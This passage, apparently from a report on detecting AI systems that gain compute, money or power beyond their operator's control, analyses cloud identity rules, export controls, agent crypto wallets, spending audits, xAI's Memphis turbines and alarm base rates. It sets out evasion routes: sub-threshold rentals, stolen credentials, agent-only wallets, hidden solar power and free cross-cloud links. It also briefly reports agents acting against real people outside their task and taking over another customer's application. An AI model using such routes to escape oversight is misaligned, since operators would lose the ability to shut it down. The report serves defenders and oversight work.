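None of the 2026 experiments tested whether an agent could obtain electricity, because every agent ran on machines that people had already connected to power. A system running on rented or stolen servers gets its power with them. It would need its own supply only if it had its own hardware, and nothing in these results suggests that a model could arrange that without human help.

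Money is the more serious omission. RepliBench covered obtaining resources, but the three experiments of 2026 did not require a model to earn or spend anything. Air and colleagues estimate that one suitable processor rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so running a copy of Qwen3.6-27B for a month would cost about $720 to $1,440. An alarm set to catch large purchases would miss spending this small. The agent would still have to open an account, and perhaps pass a provider's identity check.

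A realistic test of that step would need an agent with money and access to the open internet, which is risky. When AISI gave agents internet access for a security test, in a few runs they took sustained action against real people outside their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute then paused its riskiest security tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, before resuming most of its work around 1 October. These precautions are sensible, but they also make it harder to find out whether an agent can rent a server from a company that doesn't know it is part of a test.

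## Buying compute from another provider: customer checks in the cloud

A company that rents out servers could find out who a new customer is before giving it access, as banks have to do under "know your customer" rules. US cloud providers mostly set their own checks, and many ask for little more than an email address and a way to pay.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed stricter customer checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal was aimed mainly at foreign hackers who rent American servers, use them briefly and move on. It specifies in detail what a cloud provider should know about a customer, but does not deal with an AI agent that rents a server for itself.

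### The 2024 proposal

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service" (rented computers on which customers run their own software), including free trials. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect a name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, along with the internet addresses used to manage the account. It would then have had to verify the customer's identity, through documents or other means, well enough to reasonably believe it knew who the customer was.

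If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to check its beneficial owners, the individuals who hold at least 25% of it or exercise substantial control over it. Providers would have had to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. A violation could have cost $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

American customers would have been exempt from these requirements, but a provider would first have had to establish that they were American. US resellers would have had the same duties as the providers whose capacity they sold. US providers would have had to ensure that their foreign resellers ran equivalent checks. The rule would not have covered the foreign subsidiaries of US providers.

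A separate part dealt with AI training. If a provider knew that a foreign customer's deal could lead to the training of a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks, it would have had 15 days to report the customer's identity and the estimated number of computing operations. Being aware of a high probability of such training would have counted as knowledge, so a provider could not have protected itself by choosing not to investigate.

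BIS gave no number for "large" and planned to publish the technical conditions later. The 2023 executive order behind this part had used a provisional threshold of 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to reach that threshold.

### Objections to the proposal

Critics argued that the checks would mostly burden honest customers. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the people the government most wanted to find would lie. They could use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts that had already passed the checks.

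A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had reached a similar conclusion in 2023, finding that identity checks "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign hackers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade body for hosting and cloud companies, quoted that finding. The coalition had a financial reason to oppose the checks, since its members would have had to pay for them. But BIS had no strong reply, since it acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a precise value on the benefits.

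BIS and the coalition also disagreed widely about cost. BIS assumed that checking a customer would take 20 minutes, which the coalition put at $39. The coalition cited a survey of banks in which a single review cost between $500 and $4,500, or about 13 to 115 times as much. A bank's review is probably more thorough than most cloud accounts would need, so the survey is a poor guide to the true cost. BIS estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, partly because it didn't know whether the rule would cover 25 companies or 1,837.

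The privacy objection is more convincing. A provider can't tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so Americans would have had to prove their status too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* argued that the training reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act, which bars providers from disclosing subscriber details without a subpoena or other legal process. ITIF warned that hackers might target providers to steal customers' identity documents.

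ITIF also expected some foreign customers to switch to providers outside the US. That would hurt American companies. It would also weaken the rule, because the customers who left would no longer be subject to its checks.

### Export controls on rented chips

BIS does not appear to have finalised the proposal. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted, though the entry's copy of the text dates from March 2025. President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order in January 2025, which removed the instruction to require training reports, but the identity checks are based mainly on an order from January 2021.

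BIS has since turned to export controls. Companies in China that could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips had been renting time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that export controls did not cover renting out computing power, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

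An interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely ends that exception for advanced AI chips. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The threshold applies across linked data centres, so a provider cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several connected sites.

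The new rule usefully goes further than the 2024 proposal in that suppliers and data centres may need to know about their customers' customers, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

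The rule may still change. BIS is taking comments, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it this kind of authority, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. These measures cover where chips go and which companies use them, so they would not reveal that an AI agent controls an account.

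### What a provider can see

A provider collects several kinds of evidence about a customer in the normal course of business:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity documents | A person or company with this name exists | Who or what actually uses the account |
| Payment details | Which card, bank account or wallet paid | Whether its owner agreed |
| Processor-hours | How much computing the customer used, and when | Which program ran |
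| Network volume and destinations | Large transfers and contact with suspicious addresses | The content of encrypted traffic |
| Pattern of the workload | Whether it looks more like training a model or answering requests | Which model, and on whose behalf |

Providers can monitor customer workloads to some extent. They have to measure processor use to send a bill, and Alibaba Cloud can alert customers when one of their servers contacts a mining pool. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition therefore overstated the limits when it told BIS that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads". ITIF says, more plausibly, that providers don't collect detailed information about how customers use their servers, partly because they regard it as none of their business.

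Customers such as hospitals and rival AI companies have good reasons to want privacy, and they would not rent servers from a provider that read their files. Even a provider willing to look would have trouble interpreting what it found, because a copy of an AI model runs the same software whether an agent installed it for itself or a company installed it to answer customers' questions.

### Why no provider sees the second home

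In the earlier example, one copy of an agent runs at provider A and another at provider B. When the second copy starts, A sees no change, and B sees a new customer with a modest, steady workload, like thousands of others. Neither provider has a record that the two accounts now serve one system.

Providers could find such links by sharing data. The 2024 proposal encouraged this. A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme against abuse, and BIS would count it in the provider's favour if the provider joined a consortium that shared data while protecting privacy. The consortium was meant to detect hackers, but the same system could match a card number or a company name across providers.

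Most matches would be innocent, since many companies use two clouds on purpose. Suppose 100,000 companies have accounts at both A and B, and at ten of them an agent opened the second account without approval. An exchange would produce 100,000 matches, with no way to pick out the ten. Each company, though, could look at a list of its own accounts and tell in minutes whether it had approved the second one.

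An exchange would therefore be more useful for notifying the customer than for investigating. When someone opened an account with a company's name, card or email domain, the exchange would alert the company's security team, much as the team can be alerted to a new website certificate. Providers might resist because their customer lists are commercially valuable. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says resellers protect theirs even from their own suppliers. The exchange also wouldn't send an alert if the agent had used a stranger's name and card.

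### An AI system as the customer

Under the 2024 proposal, a customer was an individual or an organisation, and a beneficial owner had to be a human. A provider could therefore have done every check correctly and recorded a real person's name while an agent made all the decisions. If that person had not authorised the agent, they might not learn of the account until they received a bill. If they had, the record would still be valuable because investigators would know whom to contact.

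The rule would have done even less about an American AI company's agent that opened an account in the company's name, because the provider would only have had to establish that the company and its owners were American.

An agent could also use an account that someone else had opened, which a check at sign-up would not catch. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services* describes a criminal market in stolen cloud credentials, often for dormant accounts, and notes that layers of resellers make users harder to trace. Some hosts also have little interest in checking their customers. Guidance on the FBI's internet crime site, IC3, describes "bulletproof" hosting companies that lease servers to cybercriminals.

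Providers already have a financial reason to keep fraudsters out, but some fraudsters still get in. Amazon told Krebs on Security (2025) that accounts linked to Funnull, a network used to promote gambling sites, had obtained infrastructure by fraud and never paid for it. Amazon said it had suspended all the accounts it knew of. But in Palisade's tests, an agent needed an hour or less to install a working copy of a model on a new machine, so an agent could move to another machine before the provider suspends its account.

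Size thresholds would not help much either. ITIF pointed out that a customer could stay just below a threshold, and an agent might fall below it without trying. Palisade estimates that one suitable processor can run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, while the export rule's threshold is about 750 processors. The 2024 proposal required reports only for training, so running copies of an existing model would not have triggered a report at any scale. Lowering the threshold to one processor would cover the agent, but also every student and small business that rents one.

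The 2024 proposal would therefore have provided little early warning relative to its harm to privacy and competition. It would have been more useful after an alarm, when an operator or the police need to find out who holds an account and get it closed. A less burdensome addition would be for providers to ask customers who rent AI processors whether an AI agent controls the account, and who can shut it down. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) already advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract. Dishonest customers would lie, but the questions might help honest companies notice that they don't know the answers.

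### Agents that pay from their own wallets

An agent no longer needs a person to type in card details for each purchase. In 2025 the cryptocurrency company Coinbase released x402, a standard that lets a server answer a program's request with a price, which the program can pay at once from a digital wallet. Payment is usually in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. The buyer doesn't need an account with the seller. In the same year, Visa, Mastercard and Google announced payment systems that tie an agent's spending to a person's authorisation.

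By 2026, therefore, an agent could pay by card or from a crypto wallet if somebody had set it up to do so. A company can cancel a card it gave to an agent, and its bank will list every payment. But anyone with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, so if only the agent has the key, the operator can't stop the spending. Such a wallet is a second payer, like P2 in the earlier example. The issuer of a stablecoin can often freeze the tokens in a wallet, but the operator would have to identify the wallet and persuade the issuer to act.

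For customers paying by wallet, the 2024 proposal listed the wallet's address among the details to collect. An address doesn't identify the wallet's owner, so the provider would still have needed a name. It is less clear how the rule would have applied to a seller that charges for each request and never signs anyone up. Such a seller might have argued that it had no accounts to check, because the proposal defined an account as a "formal business relationship".

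There is no public evidence that the agents in the ROME or OpenAI incidents rented a server with money of their own.

### Checking the operator's own spending

The operator can look for unapproved accounts without waiting for providers or regulators. It needs a register of approved suppliers that records each account's number, who approved it, and who can close it. Staff then compare the register with bank and card statements, expense claims and the records of any company wallets. They also compare it with account lists from each provider and sign-up messages sent to company email addresses.

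The comparison has to include account numbers. If an agent opens a second account with the company's usual provider, a check of supplier names alone will miss it, because the card statement shows a charge from a familiar name. Staff should also investigate any account the company has not paid for, since it may be a free trial or somebody else may be paying.

Higher spending on an approved account matters less for detecting whether a system has acquired its own compute. It may be wasteful or even a sign of misuse, but the operator can still close the account, so the system has not gained compute outside the operator's control.

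Most mismatches will come from employees who bought something without asking. If a company makes 5,000 supplier payments a month and 1% match nothing in the register, staff have 50 to look into, or two or three each working day. That is manageable because they can ask their colleagues, whereas a cloud provider would have to ask strangers.

Monthly checks would be slow because many providers bill at the end of the month. The first charge for a new account could appear weeks after it opened, and another month could pass before anyone reads the statement. Card alerts are much faster. An operator can also give each agent a low-limit card that works only with named suppliers. An attempt to pay anyone else will then fail, giving staff a reason to look at what the agent was doing.

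None of this catches resources that the operator never paid for. When OpenAI's agents took over another customer's application at Modal, any extra charges would have gone to that customer. An agent that paid with a stolen card or mined cryptocurrency would also leave no record of the payment in the operator's accounts. The operator would then have to rely on its network records. If the agent signed up from inside the operator's network, the log of outgoing traffic should show a connection to a cloud provider that is missing from the register.

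## Generating power on site: the turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre

No AI system is publicly known to have acquired its own power supply, but companies often do. The gas turbines that xAI brought to the Memphis area of Tennessee show how outsiders find out and how long it takes them. SpaceX bought xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, in February 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI.

xAI wanted power sooner than the grid could deliver it, and it did not hide that it was using turbines, which burn natural gas to drive a generator. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that temporary generators were already running while the city's utility worked on a connection. The disputes were about how many turbines the company had and whether it needed permits for them.

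### Counting turbines in Memphis

The local chamber of commerce announced xAI's first Memphis data centre, now called Colossus 1, on 5 June 2024. Turbines began to arrive soon afterwards, and residents were the first to notice them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. The law center represents opponents of the turbines in court, so its descriptions warrant some caution, but its turbine counts are based on photographs. On 1 August the law center asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

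On 9 April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center published aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines at the site. Together they could generate 422 megawatts (MW), according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*, about as much as a gas-fired power plant in nearby Brownsville. Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, replied that only 15 were running. On 24 April the photographers flew over again with a thermal camera, and the images showed more than 30 running.

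Residents and their lawyers learned of the turbines in less than two months, but took ten months to publish a reliable count. The ten-month delay is more worrying for anyone hoping to use on-site power as an early warning, because the data centre was famous and its owner was not trying to conceal the turbines.

On 1 May 2025 the site began to receive 150 MW from a new substation. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Temporary Natural Gas Turbines Being Demobilized and Removed Over Next Two Months* (2025) announced that xAI would now remove the turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2025) reported that a satellite image from 1 July still showed at least 24. On 2 July the county approved a permit for 15. The law center writes that xAI removed all the unpermitted turbines after the civil rights organisation NAACP threatened to sue on 17 June. The removal did come after the threat, but xAI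 had planned it beforehand, so the threat can't fully explain it.

### Southaven, from 3 turbines to 69

In July 2025 an xAI subsidiary bought the site of a former power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from the company's second data centre, Colossus 2. Lawyers for the NAACP later used public records requests to get the emails between xAI, its consultant and the state's environmental regulator. Earthjustice's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026) quotes them at length.

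On 25 July xAI told the regulator that it would bring in portable turbines before it had a permit for a permanent plant. Four days later the regulator agreed that the portable turbines needed no permit, as long as each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. The first arrived on 1 August. The public learned of them about three months later, in November, when neighbours complained about the noise.

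The number of turbines then kept rising. Rozier, in *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*, reported 46 after the state had approved the permanent plant in March 2026. Court filings cited in Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) put the number at 57 by June. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, relayed that Reuters had found 59 from regulators' correspondence, whereas xAI had acknowledged 27 in January. Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*, reported the highest count, 69 turbines by July, with a capacity of about 1,775 MW.

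| Date | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | 3 | Consultant's email to the regulator |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Aerial photograph |
| 9 February 2026 | 27 | Satellite image |
| Spring 2026 | 46 | News report |
| June 2026 | 57 | Court filings |
| July 2026 | 59, then 69 | Regulators' correspondence and count |

Counting turbines understates this growth, because the later ones were larger. The 27 turbines in February had a capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, while the 69 in July averaged nearly 26 MW. The number of turbines grew by a factor of 2.6, and total capacity grew by a factor of about 3.6.

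### The permit dispute

xAI has argued throughout that it needed no permits, because the turbines were temporary and mobile. Officials in both states accepted this. The US Environmental Protection Agency did not, and said in January 2026 that even portable turbines need permits. Mississippi's regulator answered that the decision still belonged to the states, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*.

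The NAACP sued xAI over the temporary turbines on 14 April 2026, and on 6 May it asked the court to order them shut off while the case continued. In June the Justice Department sided with xAI and called the data centre a matter of "paramount national security", as *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports. The judge, Debra Brown, denied the government's request to dismiss the case. On 30 October she also denied xAI's request to dismiss it, and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the state's clean-air plan. She had still not ruled on the shutdown request, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

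The regulator responded that it was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it. In November the state's permit board upheld the permit for the permanent plant (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). That plant will have 41 turbines and a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. SpaceXSI promises on its website to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 under an agreement with the regulator (*Greater Memphis Area Site Updates*, 2026). SuperTalk, a Mississippi broadcaster, reported that the company had shut off the first 11. The regulator has since let some of the others run for five months beyond the original 12 months, because the permanent turbines are late.

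The ruling of 30 October came 259 days after the NAACP's formal warning on 13 February. In the first five months of that period, the number of temporary turbines rose from 27 to 69. The regulator, the neighbours, the press and a federal court all knew about them at the time, so better detection would have changed little.

The turbines didn't make the data centre any harder for xAI to switch off, since xAI controls them, but they did make it harder for outsiders. A utility can stop a data centre that depends entirely on the grid by disconnecting it, but once the site can generate its own electricity, somebody has to stop the generators too. Having many generators may not make this much harder, because if all 69 draw gas from one pipeline, closing it stops them all.

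### How each kind of evidence works

Thermal cameras work well on turbines because so much of the fuel's energy leaves as heat. If a turbine turns 35% of that energy into electricity, a 25 MW machine also gives off about 46 MW of heat, most of it through the exhaust stack. A thermal image gives only a minimum count of the turbines in use, because a turbine whose stack is cold when the image is taken may run at other times. On 31 October 2025, at least 9 of the 18 turbines at Southaven were running, and in late January 2026 Floodlight used a drone and found 15 of 27 running. Yet records that Floodlight obtained show that 18 had been in use since November at the latest.

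An ordinary aerial photograph shows how many turbines there are but not how much power they can produce. xAI's consultant initially put the capacity of the first 18 turbines at 400.5 MW: ten at 25 MW, seven at 16.5 MW and one at 35 MW. The consultant later gave figures totalling at least 354 MW, about 12% less. Even an observer who identifies every model correctly is therefore uncertain of the total capacity by about that much.

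Emissions permits should fill this gap, because an application lists each machine and what it will emit. But they help only if the company applies before it builds. In July 2026 Mississippi's regulator discovered at a meeting that xAI's subsidiary had already started construction on about 30 acres without the water permits it needed. Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* says inspectors thought work at one of the properties had begun around the start of the year. The possible fines became public when the company disclosed them to investors.

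Requests for a grid connection can give earlier notice. A site that needs more electricity than it has requested from the utility must plan either to get the rest elsewhere or to wait. In January 2025 xAI had asked for 150 MW in Memphis, with a request for another 150 MW still under review, and was publicly discussing an expansion that could more than triple its needs. The utility said in May 2025 that it had discussed up to 1,100 MW for Colossus 2 but had received no final request. This statement was the earliest useful sign in this case, coming almost three months before the first turbine reached Southaven. It is easier to interpret in hindsight, because a company that has made no final request may not have decided yet.

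Orders for equipment and fuel also reveal plans, though mostly to suppliers. Large turbines are scarce, and The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some at more than five years. Few buyers can get dozens of turbines without the industry noticing. A gas supplier also has to know how much fuel to deliver and where.

Satellite images can help to estimate how much electricity a site needs. The research group Epoch AI tracks the largest AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company announcements, and estimates their power from the visible cooling equipment. Comparing such an estimate with the size of the grid connection would show roughly how much power the site has to generate itself. Satellite measurements of pollution are less precise. The law center cites a study that used NASA data and found 3% more nitrogen dioxide after xAI arrived in Memphis, but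 a rise that small is hard to trace to one site unless somebody already suspects it.

### Why data centres generate their own power

Many legitimate data centres generate their own power, so an illicit power plant would not be unusual in itself. Connecting a 100 MW data centre to the grid in Northern Virginia can take about seven years, according to an International Energy Agency figure in TechRadar's *Data center providers are turning to old jet engines*. OpenAI adopted gas turbines at its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, in 2025, and in April 2026 the developer Crusoe ordered 13 generators built from old aircraft engines.

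The potential revenue explains the hurry. Gaffney cites an estimate from Cleanview, which tracks energy and data-centre projects, that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, opening a 100 MW site one year earlier would bring in an extra $1 billion or more. The fine xAI expects over its water permits, up to $6.1 million, is small by comparison.

Cleanview also found that natural gas supplies roughly 75% of the power data centres arrange for themselves, according to Floodlight. This figure is a share of power, not a count of sites. Developers publicly mentioned renewables, hydrogen or nuclear for nearly every project Cleanview reviewed, but the renewables were not due before 2028. A count of sites based on plans would be unreliable, since TechRadar reports that about half of planned data-centre developments had been postponed or abandoned by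 April 2026, partly for lack of electricity.

A row of turbines behind a data centre provides almost no evidence about whether an AI system is trying to escape its operator. Legitimate activity can often look like an AI acquiring its own resources, and the two are especially hard to tell apart here because so many companies have a strong, ordinary motive to generate power on site.

### How small a power supply can be

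A system outside its operator's control might need far less electricity than xAI does. Take one server with eight AI processors that draws 10 kilowatts (kW) around the clock. In a day it uses

10 kW × 24 h = 240 kWh

Solar panels are rated by their output in full sun. At a place that gets the equivalent of five hours of full sun a day, the server needs

240 kWh ÷ 5 h = 48 kW

of panels. The 10 kW is realistic. Nvidia's specification for the DGX H100, a server with eight H100 processors, gives a maximum of 10.2 kW, which raises the answer to 49 kW. The newer DGX B200 can draw about 14.3 kW and would need about 69 kW of panels.

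If storage and conversion waste 15% of the energy, a real installation would need about 56 kW of panels rather than 48 kW. The server also has to run at night. If the panels can power it directly for eight hours a day, a battery has to supply the other 160 kWh, and each completely overcast day adds 240 kWh to the storage needed unless the owner lets the server stop.

None of that is hard to hide. At 200 watts per square metre, 48 kW of panels cover 240 square metres, slightly less than a tennis court, and would fit on the roof of a barn or small warehouse. The panels have no exhaust stack that a thermal camera could detect and make no noise that neighbours could hear. The owner doesn't need a gas supply or have to ask the utility for a connection. Even on the grid, the server would be hard to notice, since a fast home charger for an electric car draws about as much power.

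One such server could still matter. Palisade estimates that one suitable processor can run a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, so the server could run at least eight copies.

The same arithmetic shows where the methods used in Memphis begin to work. The figures below include only the servers' power, and a real site would also need power for cooling.

| Servers | Processors | Power | Area of solar panels | Comparable supply |
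|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 kW | 240 m² | Panels on a barn roof |
| 100 | 800 | 1 MW | 2.4 hectares | A large backup generator |
| 2,500 | 20,000 | 25 MW | 60 hectares | One of the larger turbines at Southaven |
| 42,200 | 337,600 | 422 MW | About 10 km² | All 35 turbines in Memphis |

At the bottom of the table, on-site power is a usable sign. Nobody can install hundreds of megawatts of generators without suppliers, contractors and neighbours knowing, and an AI agent would need people to do the work. A system would need a supply this large to train a new frontier model or run hundreds of thousands of copies. Many legitimate sites also have a supply this large, so a defender who finds one should ask the data centre's owner who ordered the generators and who can shut them off. If the owner can't answer or didn't know about the generators, that is a much stronger reason for alarm than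 their presence.

A power supply of around one megawatt is visible but not distinctive. Hospitals and factories own backup generators of that size, and a few hectares of panels look like an ordinary small solar farm in a satellite image. Such an image might confirm a suspicion about a particular address, but searching a country for such sites would mostly turn up solar farms and factories.

Off-grid power is useless as a warning sign when the system runs on only a handful of servers, because no one would know which building to check. The photographers in Memphis already knew where to fly. Processor purchases and the servers' network traffic are better things to monitor.

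## Telling escape from ordinary resilience work

Processor purchases and network traffic are easier to monitor than solar panels on a barn, but most people who buy backup processors or network connections are engineers doing their jobs. A company that depends on one cloud account, one network route and one issuer of credentials can lose its whole service if any of them fails, so its engineers add a second of each. Their orders look much like those of an AI system trying to get beyond its operator's reach.

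### The outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, services began to fail in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that maintains the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services need. For resilience, AWS ran three independent copies of the program that updates these addresses. One copy fell behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. Staff had to repair the address record by hand.

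The outage lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025) reported that the outage disrupted hundreds of companies or more, including the stockbroker Robinhood and the software company Salesforce.

Customers could not reliably start new servers until mid-morning the next day. Some load balancers, which spread incoming traffic over several servers, dropped connections. The service that issues temporary credentials failed twice, and some customers could not sign in. To prepare for a similar outage, an engineer would want spare servers elsewhere, another way for traffic to reach them, and credentials that don't depend on Northern Virginia. A single legitimate project would therefore acquire compute, routes and credentials together.

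A second AWS region would not have prevented every problem. Some customers had trouble signing in to regions outside Northern Virginia, and users of Redshift, the AWS data warehouse, lost one way of logging in across all regions because a defect made it depend on a service in Northern Virginia. Engineers who discover a hidden shared dependency like this have a good reason to consider another provider.

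The outage may also have made some servers harder to stop. Servers that were already running stayed healthy, but AWS's management system gradually lost control of the machines underneath them. Until it regained control, the servers on those machines could not change state, for example by shutting down. An operator who wanted to stop an AI agent through AWS that night might have been unable to. Operators therefore have their own reason to want a second way to access their servers, as long as their staff control it.

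### Moves to a second provider

Anthropic's Claude stayed online throughout. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic strikes multibillion-dollar deal with Google to access a million TPUs* (2025) attributes this to the company's use of several providers. Anthropic (2026) has since announced that it will buy several gigawatts more of Google's chips. It runs Claude on three makes of chip, offers it through the three largest clouds, and says this variety gives customers "greater resilience". Someone who saw only the list of suppliers would see an AI model repeatedly gaining new places to run. This is ordinary resilience work rather than escape because Anthropic made the agreements itself, although it didn't say in the announcement how quickly it could stop Claude everywhere.

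Six weeks after the October outage, Amazon and Google began to offer private links between their clouds that customers could set up in minutes instead of weeks, according to Reuters' *Amazon and Google launch multicloud service for faster connectivity* (2025). The companies must have started work on the links well before the outage, so it probably didn't prompt them. AWS made the links generally available in April 2026, and a program can order one without anyone using the console (AWS, 2026).

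Customers can also have one free local link per region, with a capacity of 500 megabits per second. Such a link could transfer the largest model in Palisade's tests in about half an hour. An agent would need credentials at both providers to set it up, but staff who look for new charges would miss it because the link itself is free.

It is unclear how many companies have followed Anthropic's example. In Business Standard's *Firms spreading cloud reliance across providers amid outages*, a Google Cloud executive said many customers were asking Google to become their second large provider, but Google profits from that trend and the executive gave no figures. Still, it is easy to believe that customers want protection from outages. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a Microsoft failure in November that affected police departments, schools and OpenAI, and cites a survey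 in which 57% of operators said their last major outage had cost more than $100,000.

Leong, in *Don't Let the AWS Outage Erode Your Trust in the Cloud*, saw no reason to abandon the cloud, because the October outage followed a familiar pattern. It hit one region, lasted less than a day and didn't affect servers that were already running. On that view, a backup region is easier to justify than a second provider. Experts disagree about how much diversification is sensible, so a reviewer can't treat a generous amount of it as suspicious.

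Legitimate purchases can also be hurried and badly documented. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reported that drones had directly hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. AWS later urged customers in its Emirates region to move everything they could access to other regions as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware. A monitor for sudden acquisitions in unfamiliar places would have flagged customers who were following AWS's advice.

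### What EU law requires of banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act of 2022 requires banks and other financial firms in the European Union to manage their dependence on technology suppliers. Before a firm signs a contract for an important function, it must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies heavily on that supplier or its close associates. It must have an exit plan for such functions and identify alternatives. All but the smallest firms must also keep redundant computing capacity and practise switching over to it.

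The Act lets firms decide whether to adopt a strategy of using several suppliers, but its other duties push them towards doing so. It demands the most of central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds. They must have a second site far enough from the first to have "a distinct risk profile", and that separation also makes a system harder to stop.

The Act also requires records that could help distinguish these purchases from an escape. Firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and tell regulators about planned contracts that support important functions. Managers must approve the process for changing systems, and staff must record and verify each change. A depository's second site must be immediately accessible to its staff if the first fails. Firms must also design network connections that can be "instantaneously severed or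 segmented".

More detailed rules from the European Union require firms to document all their network connections, keep a register of certificates for important systems, and be able to isolate parts of the network temporarily. A bank that did all this would have systems that were both diversified and largely under its staff's control. But the Act is mainly about keeping services running. A switchover test passes if the service survives the loss of its main site, so a pass is little evidence of whether staff could stop every copy.

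### One illicit acquisition in 10,000

Suppose a large company makes 10,000 acquisitions of compute, routes and keys in a year, and one of them is illicit. Its alarm catches 90% of illicit acquisitions and misfires on 1% of legitimate ones. On average it flags 0.9 illicit acquisitions and about 100 legitimate ones, so the chance that an alarm is right is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9%

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for computer break-ins. Its example is a small installation that logs 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could misfire on only about one harmless event in 100,000. If it misfired on one in 1,000, it would raise 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

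The company in the example gets only about two false alarms a week, so its staff could investigate them all, but Axelsson worried that they would stop doing so. Research on people who run power stations and paper mills suggests that most stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. In this example, more than 99% are false.

The usual remedy is to wait for more signs. A likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable a sign is if an acquisition is illicit than if it is legitimate. The alarm's ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90. The odds before any alarm are 1 to 9,999, and each independent sign multiplies them by its own ratio. If a second sign has a ratio of 50 and a third a ratio of 20, the odds become

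(1 ÷ 9,999) × 90 × 50 × 20 ≈ 9

This means nine to one, or a probability of 90%. With the second sign alone, the probability is about 31%.

Checking only the acquisitions made through accounts that AI agents can use can work as well as adding a second sign. If 200 of the 10,000 acquisitions came through such accounts, and the illicit one was among them, the original alarm would produce on average 0.9 true warnings and two false ones, so about 31% of its warnings would again be correct. The benefit shrinks as agents take over more of a company's purchasing, and the method misses an agent that uses a credential stolen from an employee.

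### Why the signs appear together

The 90% figure assumes that the signs occur independently in legitimate acquisitions, and they usually don't. A backup site needs servers, a route to them and credentials that work there, so an engineer who acquires one will soon acquire the others.

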